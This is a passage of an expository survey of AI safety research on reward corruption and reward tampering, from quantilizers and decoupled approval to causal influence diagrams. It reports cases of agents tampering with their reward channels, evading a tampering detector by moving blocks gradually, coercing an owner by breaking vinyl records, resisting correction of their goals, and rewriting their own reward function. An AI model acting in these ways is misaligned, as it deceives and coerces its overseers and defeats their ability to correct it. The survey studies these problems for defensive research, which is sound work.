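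| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did much better on average, but their results varied a lot between runs because a run that picks the corrupt tile earns nothing.

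The details fit the theory less well. The formula gives δ = 0.8 here, but that threshold did worst of the three with one or two goal tiles. By the agent's definition, the threshold shouldn't matter, since no tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9. All three quantilizers should choose at random between the goal tiles and the corrupt tile, for an average of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results are close to this with two or four goal tiles but well below it with one, presumably because of how the agent was implemented. The gridworld also has too few high-reward tiles to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't test the bound.

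In most real tasks, an agent cannot earn reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues give a general version that samples among policies that get their rewards from different states. However, its bound can be very weak, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

### Cross-checking with decoupled data

Better data can help more than caution. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no observation from elsewhere can contradict a corrupt state's inflated reward. With decoupled data, an agent in state s may receive a report about the reward of some other state s′. For example, the robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value.

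Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. Reports received in safe states are correct, and at most q of the risky states give false ones. Theorem 19 says that if the agent can reach every state, it can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, provided that for every state s′ at least one of these conditions holds:

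- it can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state;
- it can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

Suppose that at most one state is corrupt (q = 1) and that the robot can get reports about the shower's value in three places. The report in the shower is 1, and the reports in the kitchen and the hall are both 0. If the true value were 1, both the kitchen and the hall would be corrupt, which would exceed the limit of one. The true value must therefore be 0. If the robot had only two reports and they disagreed, it couldn't tell which was correct. If as many as two states could be corrupt, it would need five reports to be sure that most were correct.

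The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the paper's example, at most one of two states is corrupt, and both report that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. If any other values were true, both states would have to be corrupt, so two matching reports are enough. When the conditions of Theorem 19 hold, the Bayesian agent that maximizes expected true reward also recovers, and its regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

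The weak point is the assumption that errors depend on the agent's location. If a supervisor is wrong about the shower and repeats the error everywhere, a majority vote will confirm it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that biased stories and irrational human behavior need a different analysis.

### Which ways of learning values pass the test

The theorem can be used to compare proposals for teaching an agent what people want. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets its conditions only if there is no corruption. In learning from stories, the agent infers values from news, novels and films. It can hear a story in many places, and a story can describe any situation, so there may be enough reports for a majority. In the paper's version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully, and this can happen back in the lab, which is a safe state.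 Everitt and colleagues think both approaches can work under fairly realistic assumptions, and they expect combining several sources to be safest.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a borderline case. The agent infers the true reward function from the actions of a person who knows it. The agent mostly learns about states it could soon reach from its current state, so it may not get enough independent reports.

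Their example has two states, and the agent can go to either or let the person's action influence what happens. Whenever it lets the person do so in state 2, it sees them choose the action associated with state 2. Either the person prefers state 2, or they prefer state 1 and the agent's sensors misread the action in state 2. Both explanations predict the same movements between the states. The person has no influence in state 1, so the agent can't learn there which explanation is true. If it considers working sensors more likely than faulty ones, it will stay in state 2 forever, which is the worst outcome if the second explanation is true.

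Defenders of CIRL argued that such an agent uses its observations only as evidence and therefore has no interest in corrupting them. An agent uncertain about people's preferences also has a reason to keep its sources of information reliable. The constructed case refutes the stronger claim that treating human behavior as evidence is enough to prevent reward corruption. It doesn't refute the first two claims, because the agent in it makes a reasonable inference from bad data and has no better data to look for. Everitt and colleagues concede that their example is much more contrived than the ones in which ordinary reinforcement learning fails, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable in practice.

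### Decoupling in trained networks

In 2020, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind extended these ideas from small models to neural networks. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world with no protected reward channel. The agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks, which it can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

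*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a new training method in this world. At each step, a supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the one it asked about.

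Suppose that working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but that tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so it learns to tamper. If it instead chooses the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, and tampers half the time, the extra 10 is added equally often to the scores for working and tampering. Working then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering 0 + 5 = 5, which preserves the true difference of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update equals the one the agent would get from uncorrupted feedback. The proof requires corruption to add the same amount to every score, whatever the agent asked about. An assistant that persuades its user to approve of one particular kind of behavior would violate this assumption.

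In the main experiment, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point and could then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. A standard agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and averaged 1.0 points. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to 6% or 12%, depending on the learning algorithm, and raised the average to 13.7 or 11.9 points, respectively. An agent with secure access to the true rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and averaged 14.8 points.

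Decoupling accounts for only part of this improvement. Agents that learned from approval of the actions they actually took tampered in just 18% or 26% of episodes, because they looked only one step ahead and didn't seek out the blocks. The supervisor was also unusually good, since the approval scores came from a network already trained on the true rewards.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a detector to penalize tampering and end the episode. The detector caught nearly all tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

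### Do capable learners pursue reward?

All this work assumes that a learner will pursue high observed reward if it can. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) defends that assumption for advanced agents. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

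The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways: they depend on the number on the box, or on the number that the camera reads. So far the two have always matched. A curious agent could easily test which explanation is right, for instance by holding a card with a 1 on it up to the camera. The card raises the reward, so the agent learns that it can get more reward by controlling the camera's input. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, and in the paper's words, "no observation can refute that." The argument needs several further assumptions, including that the agent plans over the long term, that it has no strong built-in bias against the camera explanation, and that testing this explanation has little downside.

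In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) rejects the premise for agents trained with policy gradients, a common family of methods that make rewarded actions more likely. He argues that reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to it. A robot rewarded for putting away trash will come to care about trash because that is what it was attending to when the reward came. If the robot later learns that a button delivers its rewards, it has no particular reason to press the button, and might even avoid it, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

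Turner also disputes that conclusions about ideal agents apply to real ones. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but sees no reason to think that trained systems approach AIXI as they improve. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the highest reward assume that the agent tries everything, but a sensible agent doesn't, just as a person can avoid addiction by never taking the drug.

Cohen answers that some tasks can't be done without pursuing reward. For example, suppose an agent faces one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must form hypotheses about what produces reward and act on the best one, whether reward is its ultimate goal or a means to something else.

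This answer is convincing for agents that see their rewards while they act and have to learn from them, as in the corrupt-reward model. It is less convincing for a system that has finished training and no longer receives rewards. Turner's position doesn't rule out interference. His essay includes the suggestion that an agent might seize the button to stop people from changing its values. Everitt's realistic agent resists a new goal for the same reason.

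The REALab results fit both Cohen's account and Turner's. The standard agent learned to tamper, as Cohen would predict. But the blocks were easy to reach during training, and Turner agrees that reward will reinforce tampering if the agent happens to tamper early.

Most reported cases of "reward hacking" in language models involve passing a test in an unintended way, such as by writing the expected answers directly into a program. These cases support the 2017 model, which counts a badly written reward function as corruption. They are weak evidence that the reward itself is a language model's goal, because a model whose goal was only to pass the test would do the same.

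Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* looked for tampering more directly. Researchers trained a Claude model on tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The low rate supports Turner's view, but the few cases show that training on milder gaming can lead to tampering. The model was also much weaker than 2026 models.

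Turner has since moved partly toward the opposing view. In 2025 he wrote that he had overlooked that pretraining on text gives a language model information about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about getting them. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably prefers reward to completing its task.

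### Staying close to an imitation

Developers of language models already use a safeguard similar to quantilization. They start with a model that imitates human text, then train it for reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer watching the new model act would expect to gain that it isn't the original. The hope is that if people would almost never do something terrible, a model kept close to an imitation of them won't either.

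Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that this hope can fail because an imitator may do things that the person it imitates never would. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but the imitator, having limited data, gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A new policy that also takes the action one time in a thousand can have zero KL divergence from the imitator, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

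Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that, like AIXI, considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each program that predicts human behavior, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts high-reward actions. The training data provide no evidence against the longer program, because both programs have made the same predictions so far. If the change takes 100 extra bits to describe, the longer program has at least 2^(−100) times the shorter one's weight. A policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 100 bits, however long it continues.

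More data helps very little. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A limit strict enough to rule out such policies can therefore hardly ever be relaxed.

The theorem shows that a policy with high reward and a small penalty exists. It does not show that training will find this policy, or that the policy would be harmful, unless harmful behavior is the way to get nearly maximal reward. To test the reasoning in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning, using Mixtral 8x7B as the imitator. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviors a very low probability, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and say that current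 systems are too weak to show the full failure. They propose instead an imitator that requests help when it is unsure what the person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version requires too much computation, so they could not test it.

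## From causal graphs of misalignment to causal influence diagrams

Each design described so far protects one weak point, such as the evidence about the goal, the goal itself or the reward channel. In their 2018 report on the alignment problem, Everitt and Hutter use causal graphs to look for all of an agent's weak points at once, then combine the remedies into complete designs. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. The report reads like a working document, with repeated paragraphs and unfinished sentences, and a note on its first page refers readers to the 2019 paper that replaced it.

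### Measuring misalignment

Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the expected size of the gap between the agent's utility function u and the designer's true utility function u\*:

misalignment = E | u\* − u |.

The expectation is over what happens in the true environment when the agent starts with its actual policy. Since u\* depends on states of the world and u on the agent's actions and percepts, they first replace u\* with its expected value given the agent's history. They also rescale both functions to have mean 0 and mean square 1, because otherwise multiplying one of them by ten would change the misalignment without changing anyone's preferences.

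The definition leads to a simple bound:

true value ≥ agent's own expected utility − misalignment.

The bound holds because the difference between two averages cannot exceed the average absolute difference. If an agent achieves a utility of 2 by its own measure and its misalignment is 0.5, its true value is at least 1.5. If its misalignment is 3, the guaranteed minimum falls to −1. The report still needs to specify which policy to use for the averages in the rescaling. It can't be the agent's own policy, because both expected utilities would then be 0 by definition and the bound would be trivial.

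The bound gives only a minimum, and an unintelligent, misaligned agent can still do useful things. Everitt and Hutter thought this was true of most AI systems in 2018, which had crude reward functions but little ability to exploit them. They expected the true value of highly intelligent agents to fall rapidly as misalignment grows, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the bound. The definition helps explain why misalignment can appear late. It covers only the situations that the agent's behavior leads to, so a chess agent may score well while it can't reach its own sensor, then score badly with the same utility function once it can.

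### Questioning each node

They look for misalignment by drawing the causal graph of an agent and its surroundings and checking each node. For a node that represents a function, such as the reward function, they ask whether the designers could have specified it wrongly, whether it could receive misleading inputs, and whether the agent could modify it. For a signal or a state, they ask whether it could be misleading and whether the agent could modify it in a way nobody intended.

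The simplest graph describes a reward function that the designers write before launch and never correct. The agent should earn reward along this route:

action → state → observation → reward signal.

The reward function also has an arrow into the reward signal, because it turns observations into rewards. But the action may have three more arrows the designers didn't want.

| Unwanted arrow | Hypothetical example | Use to a simulation optimizer |
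|---|---|---|
| Action → reward signal | A program that administers computers overwrites the variable holding its reward | None |
| Action → reward function | An agent designs its own software update, which always gives the maximum reward | None |
| Action → observation | A surveillance system rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras | Remains useful |

Simulation optimization means judging imagined futures by the current reward function instead of predicting future reward signals. A standard agent maximizes the first of these sums, and a simulation optimizer at time t maximizes the second:

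Σ γᵏ · rₖ

Σ γᵏ · Rₜ(history up to step k)

In the second sum, Rₜ is the current reward function, which no later action can change. Suppose, using the report's scenario with invented numbers, that the administration program can get a reward of 0.8 per step by honest work, or 1 by overwriting the reward variable and encrypting the computer so that nobody can change it back. The standard agent chooses to overwrite the variable because 1 is more than 0.8. If the current reward function gives an encrypted computer only 0.1, the simulation optimizer chooses honest work, because it uses that function to evaluate both options. Adding a penalty for tampering to the reward function would not deter a standard agent that can replace the function, because doing so would also remove the penalty.

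The current reward function can still assign high reward to faked observations, so the third arrow remains. Simulation optimization also doesn't fix a badly written reward function, such as the one that led the racing boat to circle a lagoon. And it seems to require a model-based agent, which learns an explicit model of its environment and plans with it. Model-free agents learn only how much reward to expect from each action, and Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to separate prediction from evaluation in such an agent.

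Self-corruption awareness, another tool for this graph, distinguishes the realistic agents of 2016 from the ignorant ones. An aware agent expects a changed goal to change its later actions, and an unaware agent doesn't. Awareness protects the reward function only in combination with simulation optimization, because an aware agent that maximizes the reward signal has no reason to preserve the function that produces it.

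Action-observation grounding means that the agent searches only for policies that use its original action and observation channels. It therefore doesn't consider building a second set of channels and pursuing its own agenda through them while feeding pleasing images to the first set. The report's ideal agents have this property by definition, but Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure it in a real agent.

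Letting a person give the reward directly works worse. In one scenario, a household robot can't forge its owner's reward because the remote control works only with the owner's fingerprint, so it takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward is below the maximum. The person is now the reward function, so the agent can tamper with it by threatening, drugging or deceiving them. Simulation optimization also loses most of its value, because the agent can't inspect the person's standards and must infer them from a reward signal that may be corrupt. Grounding doesn't help either, because the person judges by their own observations.

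### Three uses of future training data

The report's preferred arrangement puts a reward predictor between the person and the agent. The person supplies data, such as demonstrations or comparisons, and the predictor keeps learning a reward function from them. The agent can query this function, so simulation optimization works again. But the agent now has a new way to tamper, by changing the training data. In another scenario, an AI that manages a city learns what residents want from a web form. It discovers that it can fill in the form itself and soon uses it to approve everything it does.

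Whether the agent has a motive to do this depends on how it treats data it hasn't received yet. Everitt and Hutter compare three reward functions for judging a plan.

| Reward function | Data used to judge a plan | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Only data already received | Forged future data can't make a plan look better | The goal changes with each new batch of data |
| Dynamic | Past data and the future data the plan would produce | The agent plans for learning and has no reason to stop it | Forged data can raise a plan's score |
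| Counterfactual | Data that a fixed default policy would have produced | Removes the motive to forge data and keeps the goal consistent | Needs extra simulation and a default policy that yields relevant data |

With the stationary function, the city's AI judges its plan to fill in the form by what residents have said so far, so the forged answers don't make the plan look any better. But if the AI is self-corruption aware, it knows that real answers will change its standards and will want to prevent that, perhaps by incapacitating the people who provide the data. Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend the stationary function only for unaware agents. Even unaware agents ignore corrections they can foresee. An agent that has worked out that people object to stealing will still steal until its reward predictor has learned the same thing.

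The dynamic function lets the agent account for such corrections in advance, but it needs protection against forged data. One option is to make the predictor part of the agent's own Bayesian reasoning, since an ideal Bayesian can't expect to change its beliefs in a particular direction. But full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation, and engineers like to build systems from separate parts. With a separate predictor, the agent can instead use a corruption test, a version of the 2016 condition. A policy passes only if the predictor's expected future belief in every candidate reward function equals its present belief. The coin-flip trick described by Armstrong and colleagues would pass this test. The theorem for this design assumes a stricter version, in which the beliefs must match for every sequence of actions and observations.

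The counterfactual function is based on what residents would have written if a default policy had been running the city. The AI's forgeries therefore don't affect it, but neither do the answers residents give when the AI asks them something useful. The AI gets the information it needs only if the default policy would have produced it.

The theorems behind these comparisons rule out only what Everitt and Hutter call a direct incentive, where the agent prefers a policy because of the data that policy generates. An agent can also corrupt its data by accident, get a high reward, and learn to repeat the mistake. Everitt and Hutter rely on decoupled data to guard against this.

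The report ends with four designs. All of them use simulation optimization, action-observation grounding, decoupled data and a person who keeps supplying feedback. That feedback is a partial remedy for faked observations, since the person can tell the predictor that a situation is bad even though it looks good to the agent. The designs differ in the remaining parts:

- self-corruption unawareness with a stationary reward function
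- self-corruption awareness with an integrated Bayesian reward predictor
- self-corruption awareness with a corruption test
- self-corruption awareness with a counterfactual reward function

Nearly every component of these blueprints depends on something that nobody knew how to build reliably, though Everitt and Hutter describe the remaining problems as seemingly manageable.

### Reward tampering as a path

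The successor paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019), keeps most of these remedies but narrows the subject. It separates reward gaming, which exploits mistakes in the objective, from reward tampering, which changes the process that computes the reward. Tampering can affect the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its input. Simulation optimization becomes "current-RF optimization" (RF for reward function), and self-corruption awareness becomes awareness of time inconsistency, or TI-awareness. A 2021 revision, co-written with Ramana Kumar and Krakovna, calls agents with this awareness TI-considering and those without it TI-ignoring.

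The running example is a gridworld where an agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Each diamond there earns 1 point and each rock −1. By stepping on a special tile, the agent can change the value of a rock to +1. Delivering one diamond then earns 1 point, while flipping the setting and delivering a diamond and a rock earns 2. This motive appears in the diagram as a path:

action 1 → reward setting 2 → reward 2.

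A current-RF agent chooses its first action by the setting in force at step 1, which gives the diamond and the rock a total of 0. The arrow from setting 2 to the reward disappears, and so does the motive to flip the setting. But there is another path:

action 1 → reward setting 2 → action 2 → state 3 → reward 3.

A TI-aware agent knows that the setting at step 2 will determine its next action, so it has a reason to stop anyone, including its designers, from changing the setting. A TI-unaware agent plans as though it will keep using its current setting. The diagram of its beliefs has no useful arrow from setting 2 to action 2, so the path is broken. The paper matches each tampering problem to a path and each solution to a change that removes the path.

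The 2019 paper also shows how limited the unaware agent's acceptance of correction is. Suppose the agent can start a diamond factory that nobody can stop, and it knows that the user will want no more than a million diamonds. It will start the factory anyway, because its present reward function gives reward for every diamond. Everitt and Hutter call such an agent weakly corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist correction but may do things that make later correction useless.

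The 2018 report had only partial remedies for faked observations. A later, more specific solution uses Hibbard's idea of basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera, it still believes that the goal area is empty. However, the reward function must be able to read those beliefs, a difficulty that Everitt and Hutter raised against hand-written utility functions in 2016. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task.

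### A graphical test for incentives

With the causal graphs of 2018, the analyst had to judge each node by hand. The causal influence diagrams of 2019 also mark the agent's decisions and utility. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use this information to prove criteria for identifying possible incentives directly from the arrows. Their criterion for wanting to influence a variable covered every variable that would be useful to control, even those the agent couldn't affect.

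Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, add the missing condition. In a diagram with one decision D, an instrumental control incentive on a variable X is possible if and only if there is a directed path

D → … → X → … → U,

where U is a utility node. Their example is a system that recommends posts and whose utility is the number of clicks:

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

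posts → clicks

The user's later opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate them. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but they don't lie on such a path because the system can't change them.

The formal definition uses a counterfactual. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best policy shows political posts and 50% of users click on them, partly because earlier political posts have changed their opinions. If users saw the same posts but held the opinions they would have had after neutral ones, only 30% would click. Changing only the decision's effect on opinions changes the utility, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The definition requires such a change under every optimal policy.

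The designers can remove the path by rewarding clicks predicted from a separate model of the user's original preferences. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier recommendations. Even then, the posts may polarize users as a side effect, since the criterion covers only what the system gains by changing their opinions.

A path means only that an incentive is possible. At least one choice of probabilities for the diagram produces the incentive, but the actual system may have different probabilities. If there is no path, no choice can produce it. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists or measure its strength. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the analyst must know the causal relationships, and that such diagrams don't work well when those relationships change over time.

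### An agent inside its world

All these diagrams put the agent's reasoning outside the world it acts on, a problem inherited from AIXI. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that a real agent is smaller than the world it has to model and made of parts that the world can alter. None of AIXI's hypotheses can fully describe AIXI, because they are all computable and AIXI isn't.

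The 2018 report partly answers this by making the policy a node in the graph. Arrows run from the current state and action to the next policy, so the graph can represent an agent that damages or rewrites itself. This is enough for the questions about self-modification, but Everitt and Hutter still assume fixed action and observation channels and an objective clock. In 2019 they describe how an agent might exploit the clock by making time steps pass faster where rewards are high. An agent that copies itself onto other machines would be hard to reconcile with the assumption of fixed channels.

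Beliefs are even harder to include in the diagram. A causal influence diagram usually represents what the agent believes about its surroundings, so to represent those beliefs fully, the diagram would have to contain itself. Everitt and Hutter avoid this regress by including only the agent's stored information as a node. They argue that their agents have no motive to falsify this information, because an agent chooses its current action using its current beliefs, and false memories would only make its later choices worse.

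This argument depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. In some trained systems, one component learns a model of the world and another learns a policy that scores well in that model. The policy can exploit errors in the model to get high predicted rewards that it would never receive in reality. Everitt and Hutter reply that their claim is about the whole system, whereas here the policy component is the agent and the model is part of its environment. They expect this failure to be fairly harmless, since it usually makes the system ineffective. Even so, a diagram of the whole system can miss incentives within it.

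### From optimal agents to trained networks

A broader objection is that all these results describe optimal behavior, which training may not produce. Everitt and Hutter accept that behavior also depends on the training algorithm, the data and even the random seed. They study incentives because these indicate how behavior is likely to change as capability grows, before anyone can build such agents. Their analysis covers whether the objective rewards tampering, but not whether a trained network will adopt that objective.

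A later paper that Everitt co-wrote, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), needs weaker assumptions. It assumes only that an agent is competent at a wide range of goals, not that it is rational or built in a particular way. It proves that anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover an approximate model of its environment.

The method uses forced choices. Suppose a robot's repairs succeed with an unknown probability p. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: press a red button and then have at most k successes in 100 attempts, or press a blue button and then have more than k. A competent robot presses the button with the better odds, so its choice switches from blue to red when k is close to 100p. If it can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible, the error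 in the estimate of p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events, because a competent agent can still have large relative errors in their probabilities. It also fails for agents that care only about the next step, because they need not have learned any model. In experiments, the researchers recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption.

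In 2018, Everitt and Hutter noted that a model-free agent may learn a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues show that an agent capable of long tasks must have one, at least in the sense that its policy contains the model's information. This supports the thesis's picture of capable agents as able to predict the consequences of their actions, perhaps including tampering. Their result doesn't show that the agent plans with this model, which simulation optimization would require. It also doesn't show what the agent wants, because the experimenter supplies the goals.

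The original theorem covers only deterministic agents that can see the full state of a finite environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that picks a button by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices contain no information about p. Below that limit, randomness makes the recovered model less accurate, but the error still shrinks toward zero as the agent masters longer goals.
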